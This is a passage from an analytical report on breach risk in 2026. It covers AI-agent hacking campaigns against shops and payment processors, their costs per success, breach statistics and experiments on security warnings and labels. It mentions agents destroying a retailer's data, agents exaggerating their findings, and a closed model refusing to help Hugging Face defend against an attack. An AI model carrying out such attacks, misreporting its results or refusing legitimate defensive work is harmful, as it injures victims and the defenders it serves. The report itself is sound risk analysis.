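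The $50 is the cost of a break-in, which becomes a breach only when the intruder obtains data. Reuters could not establish how much data left the companies. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the intruder had entered a standalone site with only product support information. If one in five break-ins yielded data worth selling, the criminal would have spent $250 for each one that did. The evidence for most of the successful break-ins also comes from the attacker's own records, since few of the companies replied to Reuters.

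The sum omits the criminal's time, the servers and the work of turning access into money. An earlier campaign gives some idea of the labour. The security company Gambit recovered a criminal's server and reconstructed his attacks on online retailers from the logs. He typed 1,951 instructions to his agents (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*). At two minutes each, they would have taken him 65 hours. At $50 an hour, that would add about $3,250 to a campaign that Gambit estimates cost between $12,000 and $18,000.

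*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and at least 27 companies compromised to varying degrees. Gambit's headline figure of $25 a company is the average price of one completed scan, and most scans did not end in a break-in. If each project was one scan at the average price, the scans cost about $99 per compromised company.

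Some attackers pay less than these sums suggest because other people cover part of the cost. An AI-assisted campaign stole more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, and the victims paid most of the cost, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*.

The third campaign with a known cost ran from 17 to 25 November, when one criminal used AI agents against 26 payment and affiliate providers for about $3 per target. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports that three processors lost a total of 737,793 card numbers. About 400,000 of the cards had not expired, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). The table divides each case's AI cost by the number of successes.

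| Campaign | Targets | Successes | AI cost per target | AI cost per success | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, from 25 September | 1,200+ | 100+ break-ins | $4 | $50 | Not established |
| Online retailers, 10 to 15 September | 105 | 27+ break-ins | $25 | $99 | 600,000+ cards, over the whole campaign |
| Payment providers, 17 to 25 November | 26 | 3 card thefts | $3 | $26 | 737,793 cards |

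The November thief obtained more than 9,000 card numbers for each dollar of AI usage, if $3 covers all the agents' work. Payment firms therefore remain very attractive targets even when attacks are cheap enough to try on everyone. The other criminals were also selective. *Inside Cairn*, which Fagerland published under his first name (Snorre, 2026), translates an instruction that describes the targets as real shopping sites with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million. These records show that an attacker with a few thousand dollars can now afford to attack a mid-sized shop, but they contain no sign yet of anyone systematically attacking hobby forums.

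In Gambit's case, the agents' clean-up routine destroyed data at a bicycle retailer, so the losses went beyond theft. A user who keeps the only copy of her photos with a service has usually had to worry about outages and forgotten passwords. Careless agents are another way she could lose them.

### Prices in the laboratory

Attacks cost less in laboratory tests. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the cloud security company Wiz and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident. Three models from 2025 solved the same nine. Including failed runs, six of these cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10. On the harder sites, a run cost around $2 and worked 30% to 60% of the time, so each success cost between about $3 and $7.

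Each site had a flaw that an experienced tester had already exploited, and each contained a hidden token that confirmed the agent's success. A criminal's agent has neither advantage, and many of its targets have no flaw it can find. When the researchers gave the agents a whole domain to search, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much and the agents missed some of the nine. In a real incident, an agent worked for an hour without finding how an intruder had got in, while a human investigator who started afresh found out in about five minutes.

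In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* that the tests had cost under $50, against close to $100,000 for human researchers. The larger figure looks like a total of bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Wiz and Irregular list bounties for eight of the ten original incidents, which add up to $92,300. A bounty has to pay its finder for the searches that found nothing, and it also reflects how much the company feared the flaw. The $50 covers computing on targets with a known weakness. AI has cut the cost a lot, but by less than the ratio of the two figures suggests.

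The models have improved since. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the think tank RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents challenges that people had attempted with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Those people had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and, in some cases, a technical background. Agents available to the public in April 2026 solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions from someone who supplied no security knowledge. One agent saved time and money by building on what an earlier agent had left behind, so a service that cleans up only partly after a breach may be cheaper to breach again.

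No one was defending the systems in RAND's test, so the result applies best to neglected services. Few tests measure what an attack costs. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) observe in *Beyond Success Rate* that evaluations of security agents commonly measure the most an agent can do on a generous budget, whereas an attacker choosing among thousands of small targets cares about what the agent can do for a few dollars.

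### How many more attacks there were

Cheaper attacks raise a user's risk only if criminals make more of them or succeed more often. Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported steep rises (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

| Firm | Reported change |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers |
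| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as in October 2025 |
| Wiz | Three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches |
| Cisco | Incidents at more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up by around two-thirds on October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on October 2025, with severe incidents level |
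| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat on October 2025, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat on October 2025 |

The median rise among the thirteen firms is about two-thirds. If the yearly chance of a breach at a typical service had been 2%, a lasting rise of that size would take it to 3.3%. At that level, the traveller in the storage example would do equally well keeping her tax records online or taking them off. Sygnia's figure would take the chance to 6%, which favours taking them off, and Huntress's would leave it at 2%, which favours keeping them online. But the figures cover only one month, and the firms counted attacks on companies of all kinds, including many that never handle consumers' files.

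The firms also counted different things. Counts of requests for help can include the same attack more than once, since a victim that Sygnia turned away presumably rang another firm. Sygnia says it rejected as many victims on 29 October alone as from January to June. Counts of completed work can miss attacks, because a firm with no spare staff cannot take on more cases. Sophos's count stayed flat, but its hours per incident rose by about a quarter, so its workload grew. All of these companies sell protection or repairs and gain when customers are worried, which makes their reports of no change more persuasive.

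Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe ones held steady, and he was wary of claims that criminals using AI were overwhelming defenders. His figures fit attackers who try many more targets but get no further inside each one. That explanation works less well for Huntress, which saw no rise even though its customers are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, the group the threshold model predicts will be the main new victims of cheap attacks. Smaller firms that pay someone to watch their systems may be much safer than those that don't, so the extra victims could be among companies that no security firm monitors.

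### What the public counts show

Public counts of breaches depend less on the customers of particular firms. The main American count comes from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that has kept figures since 2005. The center counts "compromises", which include breaches, accidental exposures and leaks of previously stolen data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline*.

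| Period | Compromises | Victim notices |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,155 | 1.4 billion |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 279 million |
| First half of 2025 | 1,732 | 166 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | 471 million |

Data compromises rose only 4% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) and *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026). Within 2026, they rose from 774 in the first quarter to 1,029 in the second. The title of the 2026 release attributes part of the year's trouble to malicious insiders, whose attacks AI agents do little to make easier.

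Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a second non-profit, used notices that organisations had filed with state agencies and the federal health department. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 1,969 breaches affecting at least 343 million people in the first half of 2026. That count of breaches is 9% higher than the other centre's for the same six months, a larger gap than the yearly rise that either count might be used to detect. Counts of people affected are even less steady, because a single large breach can dominate them. One breach, at the company behind the teaching platform Canvas, accounts for nearly 80% of the 343 million, and without it the total would be about 70 million.

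These counts stop in June, and Gambit traced the campaign it described only as far back as July, so the counts neither support nor contradict what the security firms saw in October. They do show that the part of the risk that companies report was not rising sharply in the year before.

Turning the counts into a baseline risk also requires knowing how many organisations could have appeared in them. If 100,000 American organisations held enough personal data to have to report a breach, 3,322 compromises would mean a yearly chance of 3.3%. If a million did, the chance would be 0.33%. The report's illustrative 2% lies between these figures and could be several times too high or too low.

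Companies also tell the public less about breaches than they used to. In 2025, only 30% gave details of what had happened, although nearly all had done so not long before, according to Insurance Journal's *ITRC* (2026). The share of notices that left out the root cause had already risen from 65% in the first half of 2024 to 69% in the first half of 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Users who don't know the cause have little basis for judging how much a breach should lower their trust.

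### What the records miss

A count of breaches is the number that happened multiplied by the share that someone noticed and reported. If 1,000 services suffer a breach and 40% of them notice and report it, the count is 400. If the number of breaches stays the same the next year but better tools raise that share to 50%, the count rises by a quarter although nobody is less safe. If breaches instead rise by half while the share falls to 27%, the count stays at about 400. A small change in detection or willingness to report could easily produce a 4% rise.

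The prices in the table come only from careless attackers. Researchers could calculate them only because, in all three campaigns, the criminals had left a server or control panel where outsiders could read it. Snorre found more than 20 panels that were probably malicious, all with apparent financial motives, and he suspects that state-backed attackers know how to secure theirs. Careful criminals might spend less per success than careless ones, or they might choose harder targets and spend more.

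Part of the apparent surge between September and October comes from more people searching, since Fagerland went looking for open panels after Gambit published its findings. The two campaigns against shops both had instructions in Chinese and involved some of the same software, so adding their victims together might count one criminal's work twice.

### Where AI's role is established and where it is suspected

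Gambit and NorForge have direct evidence of AI's role, because they recovered the agents' instructions and logs. SOCRadar has similar evidence, but only medium confidence that agents carried out the final theft of card data. How far each intrusion went is less certain. Gambit relied on stolen data found on the server, live compromises it checked itself, and the agents' own claims of success. The laboratory tests give a reason to discount those claims, because agents without a clear end point tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings.

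A series of breaches at South Korean financial firms exposed loan systems and leaked customer data, and the authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used AI, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches*. Reuters later reported that recent hacks in South Korea and Japan were attributed to criminals who use AI, but a press attribution is weaker evidence than a recovered log. The October survey has the same limit, because its firms blame AI for the rise but their totals do not separate attacks that used it from attacks that did not.

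For a customer of a South Korean bank, the answer changes little about what to do now, because her data has leaked and she faces the same fraud either way. It matters more for next year, because a bank that was breached by a cheap automated attack will probably face many more.

### Who gets the defensive tools first

Owners can find flaws with the same software that thieves use, and some of the programs in these campaigns began as security testing tools. At Gambit's average of $25 a scan, a small shop could test itself every month for about $300 a year. The browser extension experiment described earlier cost even less, at $1.35 per program, although people still had to check the results. An owner also has advantages over a thief because she can give the agent her source code and fix whatever it finds.

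Fixing flaws takes longer than exploiting them. Successful break-ins in the September campaign typically took around 23 hours, while most businesses in the British survey mentioned earlier had no policy of installing updates within two weeks, about fifteen times as long. A flaw found by well-meaning researchers can also cause trouble before it is fixed. On 21 October, governments in Europe took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites run on. Those governments had staff who could make that decision, but a hobby forum running PHP depends on a volunteer seeing the news or on its hosting company acting for it.

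Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their strongest models. RAND's researchers mention one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but note that ordinary public models already solved their challenges. Restrictions can therefore protect services against flaws that only the strongest models find, which mostly helps services that have already fixed the easy ones. Restrictions can also stop defenders. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to an open Chinese model during an attack in July because a closed one had refused to help. It also describes the opposing worry that anyone can download an open model and use it to attack at low cost. Attackers in the recorded campaigns used both open and closed models.

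Help from human experts is also scarce. In October, Sygnia had no capacity for new business, so it turned away companies that had no existing arrangement with it. A service that has never hired a security firm is likely to wait longest when many need one at once. Security testing carries a smaller risk. Among the open panels, Fagerland found apparently legitimate security tests that revealed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked.

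### Measuring one service from outside

The figures so far are averages, but the traveller wants to know about one service. Companies sell security ratings, which they calculate from signs visible on the internet, such as outdated software or machines sending spam. The best-known academic attempt to predict breaches from such signs is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), by Yang Liu and colleagues. They collected 258 outside measurements of organisations' networks and trained a program on more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. The program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that did not.

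When breaches are rare, most flags at those rates would be false alarms. Among 1,000 services with a yearly breach risk of 2%, the program would flag 18 of the 20 that suffer a breach and 98 of the 980 that don't, so only about 16% of the flagged services would have a breach that year. The absence of a flag is more useful, since two of the 884 unflagged services, or about 0.2%, would have a breach. A user who could see the flags and chose only unflagged services would cut her risk to roughly a tenth of the average.

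The program's accuracy may not carry over to 2026, because attackers now try targets they used to ignore, and a small service that rents space from a cloud company has no network of its own to measure. Much of the risk also cannot be seen from outside. In the September campaign, the engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it, and a scan of Cummins's own network would have shown nothing about that site. The impostor in the Revolut case used a channel meant for official requests, and a scan cannot show whether staff will be deceived.

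A rating is useful to a user deciding whether to trust a service only if it is accurate enough to change her decision. In the earlier example of the traveller's tax records, the service's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. If a rating sorts the two kinds of service correctly 70% of the time, a good grade still leaves an average risk of 3.4%. Her expected loss is then $20.40, just above the $20 benefit, so she keeps the records off the service whatever the grade, and the rating is worth nothing to her. At 80% accuracy the rating is worth about $2 a year, and at 90% about $4.60, compared with $7 for perfect knowledge.

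Unlike the public counts, insurers' records show how many companies are covered as well as how many make claims. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, reported in 2024 that policyholders with one common make of network device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. That ratio helps an insurer set prices and might persuade a company to replace the device, but it is less useful to a user, who cannot see the absolute risk. Claims also record the company's losses, such as a ransom or lost business, but leave out most of the harm to the people whose data it held.

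A more direct way to measure the risk is to have cheap agents attack the service with its permission. A single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the service is secure. On some sites in the Wiz and Irregular test, an agent found the flaw in only 30% of runs, so five runs would all miss such a flaw 17% of the time. Ten runs, at $25 each, would cut that to about 3%. Where the agent found the flaw in 60% of runs, five runs would all miss it only 1% of the time. Users cannot order such a test, because attacking a service without permission is a crime in most countries. They depend on the service to commission the test and publish the result, and the service can withhold the results of tests it fails.

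## Controlled experiments on warnings, labels and reassurance

A service that passes an independent security test can publish the result, but this protects users only if they act on it. To find out whether they would, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, the message must have caused any difference in behavior too large to be due to chance.

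### Labels on shops and devices

Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti gave people in Pittsburgh $45 each to shop online with their own credit cards and keep the change. They asked each person to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator. They chose the vibrator because people worried about having it on record but would still buy it. A search engine listed real sellers of each product at about $15. The cheapest seller came first and had no privacy rating, and the best-rated ones cost a little more. One group saw the ratings as rows of green boxes beside the sellers. Another saw the same boxes but read that they rated the site's accessibility for people with poor eyesight. The rest saw no boxes.

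*Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a release from INFORMS, which published the study, reports that 47.4% of shoppers who saw boxes showing privacy ratings bought batteries from a top-rated seller, against 5.6% of those who saw no boxes. For a vibrator, the figures were 33.3% and zero. Shoppers who saw the privacy ratings paid on average 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator, about 4% in each case. Those who thought the boxes showed accessibility ratings shopped much like those who saw no boxes, so the shift came from the privacy information rather than the presence of the boxes.

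The lemons argument implies that people will pay for protection once they can see who offers it, and these shoppers did. But each group had only about 20 people, and the researchers had screened out the one in eight volunteers who worried least about privacy. The ratings covered what a seller promised to do with data, which is different from how well it keeps thieves out. Shoppers reported more concern about buying the vibrator than the batteries, but they paid no larger premium to protect that purchase. This may be because the best-rated sellers charged about $1.32 extra for the vibrator and only 63 cents extra for the batteries.

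A later experiment tested security directly, on internet-connected household devices. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues recruited 180 people online and set up payments so that participants did best by stating the price they would really pay. Participants offered significantly more for devices with better practices. The biggest price difference was between cloud storage that identified the owner and storage that did not. Participants put the least value on replacing a password with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code, mainly because they found it awkward to use.

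That ranking is a problem for anyone who hopes labels will steer the market towards safety. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only the password, and criminals now collect passwords by the thousand, but a maker who followed these shoppers' preferences would spend its money on something else. Herley might reply that the shoppers had taken their own time into account.

Labels can also attract buyers without telling them much. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between products that differed in label, features and price. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. If almost any label helps, a maker with mediocre security gains from having one. The exception is encouraging because it means people understood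 at least the worst grade. *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,371 people, who generally saw more risk where the label's designers intended them to, for example when a device's maker would sell their data.

Researchers get different answers about how much a label should contain depending on whether they ask people or watch them. Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini (2024), in *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, drew on a study in which 518 people reacted to a minimal label with a trust mark. They concluded that buyers would benefit from some of the most relevant security and privacy details on the package. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, had 500 people compare light bulbs, cameras and thermostats.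 Participants initially expected the densest labels to help most, but after using the labels they moved towards designs that took less effort. A short label with a few facts that differ between products would probably fit both findings.

Earlier experiments on seals and certificates have had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews some in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants did not know what the labels meant, and others in which seals on shopping sites raised it. It also describes a tipping point above which a label adds no trust because people already trust the product. If so, a seal would raise trust in an unknown shop but not in a famous bank, narrowing the gap between them even if the shop was no safer.

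### Whether people notice what a service leaves out

Emami-Naeini recommended a mandatory label because companies with weak security could opt out of a voluntary one if they feared losing customers (Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023)). Under Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument, a mandate would be unnecessary because buyers would assume the worst of any company that did not use a label.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that assumption with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or send a blank. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. A fully sceptical guesser would assume that any blank hid a 1.

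Senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, which matches the first step in the chain the theory predicts. But guessers who saw a blank guessed too high. Senders largely anticipated this and gained by hiding low numbers. Guessers became more sceptical only when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

In the example of five services with breach risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, this result means that the unravelling stops early. Suppose users assume that a silent service has the average risk, 6%. The services at 2% and 4% publish their figures. The one at 6% gains nothing by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the two riskier ones. Those three average 8%, so users underestimate their risk by a quarter. Players in the game corrected themselves when they saw the true number after each round, but users get feedback far less often, since a decade may pass before they experience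 a breach.

People may react more strongly when an omission is pointed out or hard to miss. Aaron Brough, David Norton, Shannon Sciarappa and Leslie John found in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2022) that people were less interested in buying when privacy information was conspicuously missing. A ratings page could use this effect by printing "did not answer" beside a service's name, so that users wouldn't have to notice the gap themselves.

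### When reassurance lowers trust, and when it raises disclosure

Most of the managers surveyed by Brough and his co-authors expected a privacy notice to make customers feel more secure. In a field study and a series of online experiments, formal notices instead lowered customers' trust and their interest in buying, even when the notices stressed protections or left out any practice that might alarm people. The paper compares this effect to bulletproof glass at a shop counter, which protects visitors but also makes them wonder whether the place is dangerous.

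The effect disappeared when customers already had a reason to distrust the firm, presumably because the notice gave them nothing new to worry about. It also disappeared when the firm added wording that showed goodwill towards customers. For someone who over-trusts a service, losing some confidence after reading a notice may be an improvement. But explanations of equal length reduce trust by the same amount whether the firm protects data well or badly. Both kinds of firm can easily add goodwill wording, so it can restore trust without helping anyone tell them apart.

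Giving people control can raise their confidence by more than the protection justifies. *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), by Laura Brandimarte, Acquisti and George Loewenstein, reports three experiments in which students answered personal questions, some of them sensitive, and learned that others might see the answers. Students disclosed less when the researchers said they would publish a random half of the profiles than when publication was certain. Their risk had halved, but someone else now decided whose profiles were published. In another experiment, students who had explicit control over publication gave more sensitive answers and let more people see them.

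The traveller could lose in the same way. Suppose she stores material that would do $600 of harm if it leaked, and the risk of a leak is 2% a year. Her expected yearly loss is $12. A new privacy setting cuts the risk to 1%. Feeling in control, she also uploads her tax records and medical letters, which raises the possible harm to $1,800 and her expected loss to $18. She may still be better off if having the records online is worth more to her than the extra $6, but the setting has not made her safer. Services that offer such settings seldom mention this. A list of what each setting leaves exposed, like Apple's table of data categories, would help her judge how much more to upload.

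### Admitting uncertainty

A company often does not know how many people a breach has exposed, and it may fear that admitting this will make it look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested more generally whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, presented either without uncertainty or with it expressed as a numerical range or in words.

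Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This suggests that a company would lose less trust by giving a range, such as "between 13 and 15 million", than by saying vaguely that the number might change.

However, readers of those articles had no reason to blame the source for not knowing the exact figure. A company that cannot count its own stolen records may lose more trust than a statistician would, because its uncertainty suggests poor record-keeping. The experiments also concerned existing facts, whereas a service that estimated its chance of a breach next year at 2% to 5% would be making a forecast. Readers might well take "up to 5%" as a promise or an admission.

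### Warnings, and why people stop seeing them

Warnings reach people as they are about to do something risky, so they should be easier to act on than a policy. Browsers have long shown a warning when they cannot verify a site's certificate, the file that proves its identity. The cause may be an expired certificate, which is harmless, or an attacker positioned between the user and the site. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) tested how people respond to this warning by asking 100 participants to look up information on several websites. Two of the sites triggered it, the participant's own bank and a university library catalogue. Participants could also find each answer another way, such as by telephoning the bank.

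Each participant saw one of five warnings, three from browsers of the time and two that the researchers designed. The table shows the click-through rate, which is the share of participants who ignored the warning and continued. Each group had 20 people, so one person accounts for five percentage points.

| Warning | Went on to the bank | Went on to the library | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
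| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| New design, one page | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| New design, several pages | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

The last column matters most for judging whether a warning helped people tell greater risks from smaller ones. An attacker who intercepts a bank login can do far more damage than one who sees a search for a library book. The Firefox 3 warning made it laborious to continue and stopped people at both sites about equally. The new designs explained the danger, and the multi-page version first asked what kind of site the user wanted to reach. Participants who saw the new designs stopped much more often at the bank than at the library, but nearly half of those who saw the best design still went on to their bank. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that browsers should show fewer warnings by blocking dangerous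 connections outright and not warning about harmless ones.

In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 42 Chinese students a series of simulated money transfers, half with a fraud warning. The warning slowed the average decision from about 1.7 to 2.4 seconds, but students refused the transfers no more often. In a second experiment, with 47 students, every transfer carried a warning, but its design varied. A red warning roughly tripled the odds of refusal compared with a blue one, and wording the warning as a command raised them by about 40% compared with wording it as a reminder.

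The transfers differed only in amount and warning, so students could not tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. No real money was at stake. A red command made students more cautious overall, which would help against fraud but also block many legitimate payments, such as rent.

Any design has to keep working when people see it repeatedly. Habituation, the weakening of a response with repeated exposure, happens largely without awareness. When a person sees a familiar image, memory fills in much of it, so the person looks at fewer parts of it and the visual areas of the brain respond less. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people as they looked at computer warnings and found a dramatic drop in activity in the visual centres after only the second exposure. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security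 Warnings*, describes a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about two seconds by the third exposure.

Anderson's group tried to slow habituation with a polymorphic warning, one that changes its look each time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) followed 15 people for five days. Each day, they viewed 260 images in a scanner, 160 of them warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied in colour or symbol, or zoomed or jiggled. Responses to both kinds fell within each day and across the week, but more slowly for the warnings that varied. Responses partly recovered overnight, and varying the warnings did not increase this recovery.

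A weaker brain response might not matter if people still obeyed the warning out of habit, so the same researchers then measured behaviour. For three weeks, students installed and ranked three phone apps a day from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. Students had to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on these four rules, and the researchers warned them that reviewing too many dangerous apps might cost them course credit. The researchers measured adherence as the share of risky apps that students refused.

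Adherence fell from 87% to 55% among the 55 students whose warning always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among the 47 whose warning kept changing. The decline on any one day was hard to notice. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7% when the look was fixed and by about 1.2% when it changed. Over the roughly 70 warnings a typical student saw, a fixed look lowers the odds of refusal from 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, which is a drop in probability from 89% to 55%.

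The students still knew the rules at the end, when they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. A survey at any point in the three weeks would have shown that they were well informed, even as they let more and more risky apps through.

Vance et al. acknowledge that, because no app did any harm, students may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms. This could explain the fall in both groups but not the 21-point difference between them, since the apps were equally harmless in each. The study also lasted only three weeks, and the researchers kept introducing new variations. Over several years, people may get as used to a jiggling warning as to a static one.

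Habituation can also make people ignore a warning they have never seen because it resembles notifications they dismiss every day, as *When information security depends on font size* points out. Users may therefore skim past a breach notice from a service that often emails them about rising AI attacks, particularly if the notice has the same logo and layout. Because people regain some of their response after a break from warnings, sending fewer messages is the easiest remedy.

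### What a breach notice can get people to do

Protection motivation theory, from psychology, holds that people decide whether to protect themselves by judging how bad a threat would be, how likely it is to affect them, whether the recommended step works, whether they can manage it and how much effort it takes. The theory implies that a good notice should address both the threat and the means of coping with it, since a notice that only frightens people would not help them judge the recommended step.

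Zou, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, tested whether adding text to a breach notice leads people to change their passwords. In summer 2022, they recruited Americans online and looked up their email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public database of leaked accounts. Each of the 1,386 participants saw one real breach that had exposed a password linked to their address, with a recommendation to change it. One group saw nothing more. A second also read about the threat, including that criminals automatically test leaked passwords on hundreds of accounts. A third read step-by-step instructions instead, and a fourth read both texts. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had changed the password and received 1,175 valid answers.

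| Message | Intended to change the password | Reported changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| With the threat | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| With instructions | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| With both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

The threat alone increased intentions to act the most, but the combined text increased reported action the most. A company that judged its notices by asking recipients what they planned to do would have picked the wrong one. The combined text raised the share who reported acting by 8.4 percentage points, a relative increase of a little over a third. The paper describes this as 1.54 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which sounds larger than the change in the share.

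The evidence for even this effect is modest. Tests across all four groups together found no significant difference in intention or action. Two of the six planned comparisons with the basic recommendation passed the 5% significance threshold. If none of the texts worked and the six tests were independent, at least one would still pass by chance about a quarter of the time. However, all six differences favoured the longer texts, and the gap in action remained after the researchers allowed for age, income and attitudes to security.

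People often failed to change their passwords for reasons that better wording could not fix. The breaches were about five years old on average, and 82% of participants had not known that they were affected. Most rarely used the account. Common reasons for doing nothing were that the account was inactive or that people did not think they had one. Some who did try found that the site no longer recognised them or never sent the reset email. Participants who read instructions saying that a change "only takes a few minutes" felt no more capable than those who did not. Many protected themselves in other ways, by deleting the account or changing passwords on accounts they cared about, so counting only password changes on the breached account understates how many people acted.

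The odds of acting fell by about 11% for each year since the breach, although an old password remains useful to a thief for as long as its owner keeps using it. People who had reused the password elsewhere had three times the odds of intending to change it but were no more likely to report doing so. About half of those in the follow-up left the passwords on their other accounts unchanged. A breached service cannot change those passwords for them, so it should probably put that request first in its notice and send the notice soon after the breach.

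A notice could also change how much people trust the company. *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?* (Schlackl and Pethig, 2024) reports a pilot in which 95 American adults named their mobile phone provider. Some then read a short invented news item about a breach there, while a control group read nothing. The control group rated the provider's competence at 5.72 out of 7 and those who read the news rated it at 5.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The news readers' general attitude to the company was 0.86 points worse, the only statistically significant difference between the groups.

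With about 33 people in each group, the pilot could have missed a fall in rated competence of up to about 0.7 points. Still, customers barely changed their view after news of a breach at their own provider, although in the earlier example with weak and strong services such news should raise the chance that a service is weak from 20% to 56%. They may have doubted the news, expected breaches everywhere or trusted a provider whose phone calls had worked for years. Another group read about a breach at a provider they did not use and judged that company much more harshly, but the comparison is unreliable because 22 of the group's 29 members were placed in it for using a smaller provider, and such customers may already have disliked the big companies.

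People's reactions to a privacy scandal can also fade. Svirsky (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between keeping their data private and receiving an extra 50 cents. In one version, the screen hid which option protected their privacy. Participants could click to find out, but for most of the study many did not. Before a privacy scandal, 40% got the private option. During the scandal, more of them clicked, and 58% got it. Forty days later the figure was 46%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the level before the scandal.

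### From the laboratory to the user's own screen

People may ignore security warnings in a laboratory because they feel safe there. Andreas Sotirakopoulos, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov repeated and extended *Crying Wolf* in 2011 with a broader group of participants, who used the browser of their choice. Participants often ignored warnings that they said they would heed at home, and explained that the study seemed safe. If that is right, *Crying Wolf* overstated how often people ignore warnings. Telemetry, the data that browsers send back from ordinary use, also shows people heeding warnings more often than in that experiment (*Alice in Warningland*). But participants may describe their own habits as safer than they are, so the replication cannot show how large the error was.

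This kind of bias has less effect on comparisons within an experiment. If the laboratory makes everyone careless, the old and new warnings both work less well, but the new one can still do better. The bias matters when the artificial setting favours one group. For instance, if someone paid to shop looks at every label on the page while a hurried parent at home sees none, the Pittsburgh experiment would overstate how much a privacy rating affects an ordinary search.

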